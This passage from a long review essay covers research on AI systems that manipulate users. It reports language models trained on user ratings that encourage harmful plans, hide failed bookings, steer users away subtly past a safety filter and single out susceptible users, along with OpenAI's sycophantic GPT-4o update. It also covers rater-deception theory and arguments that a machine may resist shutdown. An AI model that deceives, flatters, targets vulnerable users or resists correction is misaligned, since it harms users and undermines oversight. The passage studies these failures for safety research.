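The main runs used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Williams and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write roughly 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | User's situation | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | wants to go on drinking, gambling or stealing | encouraged it |
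| Booking | 2 | wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | claimed success, ignored the failure or talked the user out of booking |
| Advice | 2 | is unsure whether to try something harmful | left out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | 1 | asks a question that reveals a political view | agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

Each round of training had four steps:

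1. The model replied to a new batch of situations.
2. A second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program labelled the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

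The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The model found better-rated replies only by random variation, and in most settings the best-rated replies went against its earlier safety training. It still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, also became more harmful under the same training.

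Most of these simulated users do not change. For example, the gambler in the therapy setting wants approval before the conversation starts, and the model earns a high rating by giving it. The user changes only in the advice setting, where a user who tries the harmful thing enjoys it and rates the model's later replies more highly. The authors call this assumption unrealistic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ratings reward harmful replies than that they reward changing what people want.

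These one- and two-reply conversations support Carroll and colleagues' argument that a short horizon doesn't rule out harmful influence. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and predict that better methods would make manipulation more effective.

### When one user in fifty is susceptible

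In the main runs, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for failed bookings, since users can't see that the booking failed, but many people who confide in a therapy chatbot would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. A profile attached to each conversation described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent, and the simulated ratings matched the profile. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice.

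Invented ratings show how targeting susceptible users can raise average satisfaction. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. The average rating is 6.94 if everyone gets honest advice, 2.14 if everyone gets encouragement, and 7.04 if susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see targeting as a gain of 0.1 points over giving everyone honest advice.

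Targeting requires the model to recognize susceptible users. At these ratings, encouraging a user raises the model's expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When one user in fifty is susceptible, the model needs a cue more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A profile describing the user as gullible would easily be enough, but real conversations may seldom contain such a strong cue.

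Follow-up tests, with users split evenly between susceptible and non-susceptible, suggest that models can also identify susceptible users from weaker or odder cues. In one test, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the gullible one. Without profiles, and with opening messages that were hard to tell apart, the model struggled to target susceptible users when it had one reply but not when it had two. When the opening messages were identical, it could learn a user's type only from how the conversation went. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

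Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender had also learned which way a user leaned before choosing what to show, so the earlier work had predicted targeting. The language model targeted users with free text, based on a cue that was linked to susceptibility only in the training data. Training on paid raters' feedback leaves less room for targeting, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

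Williams and colleagues chose both the 2% share of susceptible users and the way those users rate. No one has shown that one real user in fifty would reward encouragement to steal. They reply that their result matters as long as some small fraction of users give such ratings, and that trying the experiment on real people would raise ethical problems. As support, they cite a study with human raters by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

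### Filters, safety data and benchmarks

The formal models did not cover how a trained assistant would respond to ordinary safety measures. Williams and colleagues tested two of these measures. They mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, in some runs as much as 75% of the data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to find and remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting.

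In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It learned this even though the filter could see the failed tool call and the filter's instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. Users would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but they may never learn that the model steered them away from a trip. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained.

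Standard tests missed most of the harmful behaviour. On two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the scores even though the therapy model still encouraged its users' worst plans. The benchmarks contain no profiles of gullible patients, so they never trigger the behaviour. A developer can look for it in conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators don't have these.

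*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) suggests that more varied tests may not be enough either. It measured manipulation by six recent language models in 13,590 scenarios, with tasks that included bargaining over tokens, arguing a false claim before a jury, and selling a product with known defects. It ranked the models on each of five tasks by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task. Each correlation rests on only six models, so any single figure is unreliable, but there is no sign of a stable trait that one test could measure.

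Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write private notes before each reply. In these notes, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, it described a small dose as the way for him to keep his job. It also wrote that it was agreeing with him to keep him coming back. Read literally, such notes would meet the criterion of intent, since they connect the reply to its effect on the user. Williams and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer and because their prompt pushed it hard to name a motive.

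### Raters who see only part of what happened

The booking failures have a theory of their own, which appeared a few months before the experiment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), with Russell among them, asked in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what RLHF teaches when raters cannot see everything the assistant does. In their model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s), but the rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected value under that belief, written G_obs(s). Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the assistant to maximize

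J_obs(π) = E_π[ G_obs(s) ]

instead of the true expected value J(π) = E_π[ G(s) ]. The theory describes how good the assistant's work looks to the rater, and the gap between the two quantities can go either way:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the value of the assistant's behavior, and E⁻ is the amount by which the rater underestimates it. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimate and a higher J_obs, the average value as judged by the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimate but also a lower true value J, because it spends effort on showing the rater that it performed well.

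Their examples concern an assistant that installs software. In a version with invented numbers, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message −1, a failure with the message hidden −3, and not trying 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%. The rater therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6.

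| Policy | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| do not install | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. If the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above one in three, RLHF would instead select the policy that shows errors.

Now suppose that successful installations leave no message by default. The assistant can instead print a long log that proves success but annoys the user, which reduces the value of success from 6 to 5. An empty log now means either a quiet success or no attempt. The last two columns give the rater's view when they think the chance of a quiet success is 20% and 50%.

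| Policy | True value | Rater at 20% | Rater at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| install quietly | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| install with a long log | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| do not install | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Feedback from the sceptical rater trains the assistant to print long logs, which is called overjustification, while feedback from the trusting rater trains it to do nothing and still get credit for the installation. A quiet installation would serve both raters best, but neither gets one.

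Lang and colleagues prove that this holds generally when each state always produces the same observation. If a policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose by a standard formula. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic, so real raters would probably do no better.

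One possible repair is to give the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and believed. In four small tests, this led to the best policy three times, though the authors attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed when the ratings could not contain the information needed. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so even unlimited ratings would not show how much the rater minds the setting. Designers would also have to know each rater's beliefs, which is hard when the log runs to thousands of lines.

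The theory predicts the booking assistant's silence about the failed tool call. It does not cover the false confirmation, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the assistant says has no direct effect on what the rater observes. The theory also keeps the rater's reward function fixed, so the assistant can corrupt the rater's beliefs but not their preferences. The right answer in such cases is what the rater would say after seeing everything. The cases of Bob and Alice have no such answer, because more information would not settle which of their selves should judge.

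### A withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the model had become noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It acknowledged that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies. It also said the assistant's memory of past conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

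The OpenAI case is the closest public parallel to the experiment by Williams and colleagues, published less than six months earlier. It is milder, since the rating signal was one among several, and nobody has published a test that isolates its effect. The account also comes from the company itself. Still, the model changed in the direction predicted by the research, and the company failed to catch the change, also as predicted. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations looked good and that users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

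The theory of performative prediction shows that a model can do well in an A/B test by steering users as well as by learning about them. If users like being agreed with, the more agreeable model will score higher in a test that measures whether they like the model. A longer test would not necessarily correct this.

### What users approve of

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people like sycophancy even when it affects them badly. It first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its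 replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments found in people the link between influence and approval that the simulations had assumed. A system trained on these participants' ratings would be rewarded for the same replies that made them less conciliatory. But the experiments measured intentions soon after the conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether people's wishes for their relationships changed permanently.

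In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model graded each conversation on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

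Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development. In the worst cases, the assistant confirmed people's beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, or wrote their romantic messages word for word.

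The grades were within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe counts as agreement. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing subjects than as exact counts.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model (or reward model) sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may conflict with people's long-term interests, but add that people may want to defer to an assistant. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They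 do not know why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain it.

In the formal models, only the system takes the initiative, but these users took much of it themselves. They typically asked the assistant to confirm a belief, got confirmation, and built on it in their next message. A transition function can represent this because it only specifies which state follows which, but Bob's example does not include a case where he asks for conspiracy theories.

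The problem in Alice's case also arose in this study. Most people who acted on false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed continued to express those beliefs and voiced no regret. The researchers could still identify these cases because beliefs can be checked against the facts, but changed values cannot be checked that way. They found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual harm to value judgements, but warn that this does not show that none occurred. Their method depended largely on people voicing regret within the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would see nothing to regret.

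### What models can do when told to persuade

Training on approval may reward a model for influencing users without making it much better at doing so, and a model skilled at influence may have no incentive to use that skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and two other universities, measured only persuasive skill in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

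In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by supplying information. They compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic. A later experiment measured persuasion by professional canvassers in the same way.

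| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and 12 with it, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell whether a persuader's claims were true. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers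 from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months.

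The earlier models made extreme assumptions about how long a shift lasts. The user in the two-post feed never shifts back, while Bob recovers as soon as the system stops. Real attitudes fell between these extremes, with roughly a seventh of the effect left after most of a year. A canvasser usually gets one conversation, but an assistant that people consult every day could renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, but they measured opinions on policy and did not test whether anyone came to want different things.

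Their participants' attitudes moved far more than those of viewers who chose from slanted menus in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A menu leaves most of the choice to the viewer, while these persuaders argued for one position and answered each objection. If the comparison is fair, a chat assistant has more power over its users than a feed does, and a wrong incentive in its training would matter more. Neither the size of the effects nor their decay followed from any of the formal models, because the modelers chose the numbers for how a person responds.

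### Rewarding one reply at a time

MONA, the one-step training method of Farquhar and colleagues, relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences. In a conversation, the natural step is one reply, so the method would not change two of Williams and colleagues' settings, therapy and politics.

MONA would help more in the advice setting, where the model nudges people towards a harmful choice to get better ratings later in the conversation. Those later ratings would not count towards the earlier reply. In the booking setting, MONA would remove any gain from later turns, but a false confirmation pleases the user at once and would still earn a good rating.

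An agent trained on one step at a time will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained on the whole task. In the loan experiment, for example, the ordinary agent scored higher by using the applicant's nationality. Giving up the extra reward is worthwhile when it comes from cheating, but the method has no way to distinguish cheating from an excellent strategy. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be excellent, and an overseer who approved only moves that made sense would probably have rejected it.

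In the paper's grid world, the agent did the intended task more reliably when the overseer's foresight was good. When the foresight was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but longer horizons also made cheating more likely. The paper does not recommend MONA for current systems. It advises developers to improve monitoring first and to reserve MONA for systems whose cheating people can no longer detect.

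The choice of overseer matters at least as much as the horizon. In the booking setting, an overseer who saw the tool call could refuse to approve a false confirmation. But the filter that Williams and colleagues used also had access to the tool call, and it still let through replies that talked users out of booking. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. A reply that asks a traveller about the weather may be too large a unit, because whether it is manipulative depends on why the assistant asked.

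Liang and colleagues, whose work the MONA paper discusses, take the opposite approach and show raters a simulation of the outcome before collecting their ratings. A traveller who has seen that no ticket exists will give the assistant's false confirmation a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues object that rewards based on outcomes bring back the incentive to plan for them, as happened in their loan experiment. Like the final-reward objective, hindsight ratings also rely on the person's judgement at the end, so they would penalise an assistant that lied to Alice about a booking but give a top rating to one that had talked her out of caring about her health.

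## Does this work answer the charge that publishable research avoided the hard problems?

Several papers on influence report failures of RLHF, of a safety filter or of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024. Critics accuse safety research of picking problems on which it can claim success. Whether the work on influence is an exception depends on what they mean by a hard problem, and their definitions differ.

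### What the critics call hard

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists 43 numbered points about why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI here means a system with the kind of broad intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack. In item 38, he charges that almost everyone in AI safety tackles problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success", because they would only fail at harder ones. He adds that the field cannot tell real progress from noise. MIRI's edited version of the list, last updated in May 2025, keeps this passage without a number.

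His standard for success is lower than one might expect. He would accept an AGI that carries out some enormous task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that he is not asking for a perfect match with human values. The difficulties he lists include these:

- Developers must get a dangerously capable system right on the first try (item 3).
- Training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective in new conditions (item 16).
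- Ratings are not a reliable sign of good behaviour, because a system can also earn them by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give them (item 18).
- A system that resists being shut down is the normal result of reasoning about consequences, and MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for one that doesn't (item 23).

Item 20 begins "Human operators are fallible, breakable, and manipulable", but its argument is mostly about error. Raters make predictable mistakes, so a model that predicts their ratings well has also learned the mistakes. A system that maximizes the predicted rating will then seek out the cases where raters go wrong. Item 18 is closer to preference manipulation, since a corrupted operator may approve sincerely.

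In his 2022 essay *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, Soares, also of MIRI, says he thinks it is harder to work out how to aim an AGI at all than to work out where to aim it. His main worry is that an AI's abilities will extend to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants by giving them appetites such as hunger and the sex drive. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception but kept the appetites. Soares expects a similar break in AI when a system's skills suddenly reach far beyond its training, which he calls the sharp left turn.

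In a second essay that year, Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans and concluded that most either assumed this problem away or worked on something else. He praised the people involved and said that other real problems deserve attention too. The papers on influence are not among those plans.

One of the few plans he credited with attacking the problem was John Wentworth's, and Wentworth later wrote a bleaker assessment. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines a newcomer who takes up the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Another newcomer picks an easier problem, has modest results to show, and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, most of the people who remain work on easy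 problems.

The hard problem in Wentworth's essay is sensor tampering. If an AI can interfere with the instruments people use to check on it, they may never find out that something went wrong, so they can't learn from the failure or train against it. He describes a researcher who notices this, sees no way to begin, and switches to an easier version by adding a simplifying assumption. Wentworth assumes that most of the field does this and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His essay therefore explains how a field could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that this one did.

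A person who gives feedback is a sensor in Wentworth's sense, and changing what that person wants is a way of tampering with the sensor. Influence on people therefore bears on both his problem and Yudkowsky's. Soares treats this influence as more of a side issue. He considers training an AGI to be truthful harder than training it to make diamonds, partly because someone would have to decide which ways of presenting things to people count as manipulative.

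Soares would also deny that the cases of Bob and Diana are the hard part of alignment, because which of a person's selves a machine should serve is a question about what goal to give it. He would give the first AGI a limited task that ends the period of greatest danger, and leave such questions to a slower process afterwards. This would postpone the question of legitimate change, but the problem of influence would remain, because people would still have to read and approve the machine's proposals.

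### Three readings of the charge

The charge could mean that researchers never modelled the hard problems, modelled them only in simplified form, or have not solved them. The table lists ten of the main papers on influence. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are the leading machine-learning conferences, AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general, and AIES covers AI and ethics. Some papers circulated as preprints a year or more before the conference.

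| Paper | Venue | What the researchers assumed or supplied | What they proved or showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | ICLR workshop 2019, longer preprint 2020 | Rules for how simulated users change | Tuning from outside can undo a learner's short-sightedness |
| Armstrong and colleagues | IJCAI 2020 | How the agent's actions affect what it learns | A riggable learning process can lead to certain loss |
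| Everitt and colleagues | AAAI 2021 | A correct causal diagram | Which incentives a diagram allows |
| Carroll and colleagues, on recommenders | ICML 2022 | A formula for how people choose | A penalty reduces shifts in simulated users |
| Farquhar and colleagues, on path-specific objectives | AAAI 2022 | Which states are delicate, and how they would develop by default | An objective with no incentive to control those states |
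| Kasirzadeh and Evans | AIES 2023 | A rule for polarization | A simulated recommender learns to polarize its users |
| Carroll and colleagues, on changing rewards | ICML 2024 | All of a person's reward functions, and what changes them | Eight objectives, each with a failure |
| Lang and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024 | Raters' beliefs, and fixed values | RLHF can favour deception or showing off |
| Williams and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Simulated users' ratings | Language models learn to target susceptible users |
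| Farquhar and colleagues, on one-step training | ICML 2025 | An overseer with some foresight | No gain in training from influencing later rewards |

Researchers had already modelled influence on people when item 20 appeared in 2022, and at least four of these papers had passed peer review by then. The idea is older still. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) described an agent that learns its values from observation and is therefore selecting the values it will come to have. Armstrong pictured it as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to settle the values of its successor. The critics never explicitly said that nobody had modelled manipulation. Soares's statement that almost nobody works on the hard problem refers to the sharp left turn, and none of the ten papers is about that.

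Krueger and colleagues' paper on auto-induced distributional shift influenced much of the later work, and it fits the story of neglect better than any other paper in the table. They presented the work at an ICLR workshop on safe machine learning in 2019, with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the authors. They posted the longer paper on arXiv, the preprint server, on 19 September 2020. The listing has only one version and names no conference or journal, so the workshop is the only known venue for the work. Authors do not always add such details, and a listing wouldn't record a rejection, so it is unclear whether reviewers turned the paper down.

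Researchers did model the problem only in simplified form, as every entry in the table's third column shows, but simplification weakens some results much more than others. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective loses its guarantee if the designers get the user's psychology wrong. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 result holds up better because it lists failures that occur even when designers know everything the model requires them to know, though only in invented cases.

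Nobody disputes that the problem is unsolved, least of all Russell or Carroll and colleagues. But if the charge means only that, it is a weak criticism of how researchers choose problems, because a field that worked only on the hardest problems would have fewer solutions than one that avoided them.

### Researchers who published their own failures

Yudkowsky says that in a world likely to survive, people would look for flaws in their own plans rather than leave that to others. Some of the work on influence meets this standard. Two years after proposing their penalty for recommenders, Carroll and colleagues criticized a similar approach, natural shifts reward. Krueger and colleagues said in their 2019 abstract that they had validated a remedy, and in the 2020 paper they also reported where context swapping failed.

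Researchers in the field can also recognize some kinds of progress. Carey and colleagues showed that, under the 2019 test for incentives, a chess program would count as having an incentive to make its opponent resign, and the 2021 definition fixed this. Armstrong and Gorman pointed out on a discussion forum that a system with no incentive to change people may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues responded by adding a stability condition, and Carroll and colleagues later counted side effects as influence. These corrections within a small set of models can't show that the models are about the right thing, but they do count against the claim that nobody in the field can tell a good result from a bad one.

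Wentworth could reply that negative results are publishable too. Proving that an objective fails on a toy example is far easier than building a system that doesn't fail, and a researcher who does it still gets a paper and keeps their funding. In his story, however, the person who discovers that a problem is hard leaves the field without recording what she learned. If she had published exactly why her approach failed, the next person could have started from there.

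The experiments on chat assistants come closest to something Yudkowsky himself recommends, within limits. In item 13 of MIRI's version of the list, he considers producing the problems of advanced AI early, in the laboratory, to study them. He says this helps only to the extent that researchers forecast the problems correctly, produce all of them, and find solutions that still work on advanced AI. Williams and colleagues forecast and produced one such problem, but found no dependable solution even in the laboratory.

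The filter Williams and colleagues used also bears on item 27, where Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts the detector misses. They filtered conversations rather than thoughts, but saw much the same thing in the booking setting, where the model replaced an obvious deception with a subtler one.

### Goals that training does not determine

The first argument against calling this work a counterexample is that most of the theory assumes a trained system will pursue its written objective. Everitt, Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues analyse the best policy for that objective, and conclude that the system has no incentive to influence people if the objective gives it no reason to. Yudkowsky, in item 16, and Soares, in his sharp left turn argument, both deny that a trained system will necessarily pursue its written objective.

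The two-post feed can illustrate the gap. Suppose engineers train it only on new users and on sessions that last one round, and reward it for each click. They do this on purpose, so that nothing in training rewards changing a user. A learning system could end up with any of these rules:

| Rule the feed has learned | Posts in a one-round session | Posts in a two-round session |
|---|---|---|
| Show the post most likely to get a click now | moderate | moderate, moderate |
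| Always show the moderate post | moderate | moderate, moderate |
| Get as many clicks as possible before the session ends | moderate | provocative, provocative |

All three feeds earn 0.5 clicks per session in training, so the reward does not distinguish between them. A causal diagram of the training objective has no path through the user's later state, so it correctly shows no incentive to influence that state. But if the platform later lengthens its sessions to two rounds, a feed that learned to maximize clicks over the whole session will start making users angrier. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for one-step training.

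It is an open question how often real training would produce the more ambitious rule. Soares relies mainly on human evolution, a single case, and he imagines an opponent pointing out that natural selection was not an attempt to make creatures want descendants, whereas engineers can watch for bad goals and train against them. The value of the work on influence depends on who is right. If systems end up roughly pursuing the objectives we train them on, finding an objective that does not reward manipulation is a large part of the job. If they don't, a better objective may make little difference to what a powerful system does.

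Krueger and colleagues come nearest to this problem. Their learners became far-sighted although the reward covered only the present round, so they did study a gap between what engineers specified and what they got. But that gap arose because population-based training indirectly rewarded cooperation, and the researchers could partly remove this incentive once they had found it. In the feed above, nothing has rewarded the long-range rule over the others, so there is no such incentive to remove.

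Williams and colleagues' language models are also an exception, since the researchers trained them and observed their behaviour. However, they tested the models in conversations like those used in training. The sharp left turn concerns behaviour far outside training, which they did not measure.

### Influence that nobody foresaw

A path-specific objective protects only the part of a person that its designers name, and a more capable system would presumably find more routes of influence that they left out. In item 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone from the thirteenth century who studies the design of an air conditioner and still can't understand why cold air comes out. People might likewise see a machine's strategy for influencing them and not know why it worked, because nobody fully understands why minds are prone to illusions, hypnosis and mania.

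Krueger and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that by managing incentives, designers can discourage whole classes of strategy, including any that depend on manipulating preferences, "without knowing their exact instantiation". A feed that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to make a user angry, addicted or lonely for the sake of later clicks, even if its designers never considered those strategies. Short horizons therefore handle unforeseen influence better than objectives that protect a named variable. They don't help with influence that increases the immediate reward, such as flattery, and the system must still have a short horizon after training, which brings back the problem of learned goals.

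The booking model's remarks about New York's weather are a small example of influence that the designers had not planned for, but the authors could recognize the trick when they read the conversation. Yudkowsky worries about tricks that readers would not recognize, and a study that relies on people or weaker models to label its results cannot find those. The recommender simulations are even more limited, because the researchers wrote the rule by which users change, so an agent can exploit only the weaknesses they put in.

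In an exchange that Soares published in 2022, Armstrong said that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful for extending reward functions to new situations but had run their course, perhaps temporarily, and that new insights now had to come from practical experiments. His example was an image classifier that asks for help when a smiling face has the word "sad" written on it. Soares thought this was a reasonable tool to have but did not see how it would help to aim an AGI.

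### Fully updated deference

The critics also object to Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want. The uncertainty was meant to make a machine corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. In an assistance game, a person who reaches for the off switch gives the machine evidence that it was wrong about what they want.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this may not last. An example with invented numbers shows the argument. A machine believes that people are equally likely to want A or B, and a plan for one is worth nothing if they want the other. Once it knows which they want, it can achieve 10 for A or 6 for B. People know what they want but are less capable, so on their own they achieve 7 for A or 4.2 for B. If the machine acts now, its better choice is A, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it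 lets people switch it off, the expected value is (7 + 4.2)/2 = 5.6, so it defers.

But the machine can also refuse to be switched off, find out what people want, and then act. If finding out lowers the payoff by 0.5, this option is worth (10 + 6)/2 − 0.5 = 7.5, which is more than deferring is worth. Once the machine has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and a machine that anticipates this has a reason to resist at the start.

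Designers might try to make the machine believe that it cannot learn the answer by watching people. Arbital explains why this fails. The machine deferred only because it believed that people act on what they really want, and if they do, watching them is informative.

This matters only because the machine might learn the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks what the colour is, hears "red", and carries on with red paperclips, having learned everything its goal required. The post also records an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, and attributes their disagreement to whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct.

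Russell answered that the paperclip case requires a machine that gave every other human wish a probability of zero from the start, which a sensible designer would avoid. He added that if the machine's goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get about 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky replied that any rule we can now write down for learning human wishes would settle on something far from them, even after seeing all the evidence. He accepted that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves, which makes Russell's approach progress of a kind, but he argued that it doesn't make the machine any easier to switch off.

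Some researchers who favour assistance games don't see the machine's refusal as a flaw. They argue that parents don't serve a toddler by obeying when it wishes them dead in a tantrum. They also expect a well-designed machine to be very patient. If it has a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human wishes uses a millionth of its time, which is worthwhile if the chance of doubling the result is more than one in a million. They concede that the safety margin may be thin, since a small error in how the machine interprets people could give it the wrong goal and leave no way to switch it off.

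The defence also requires a machine that reasons in this way. Developers of current systems train a network and keep whatever performs well, and nobody knows how to make sure the resulting network is uncertain about people's wishes in the required sense. Russell replied that this is a limit of deep learning, not of AI as a whole, and that future systems may combine learning with parts that people program directly.

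### When the machine can change the answer

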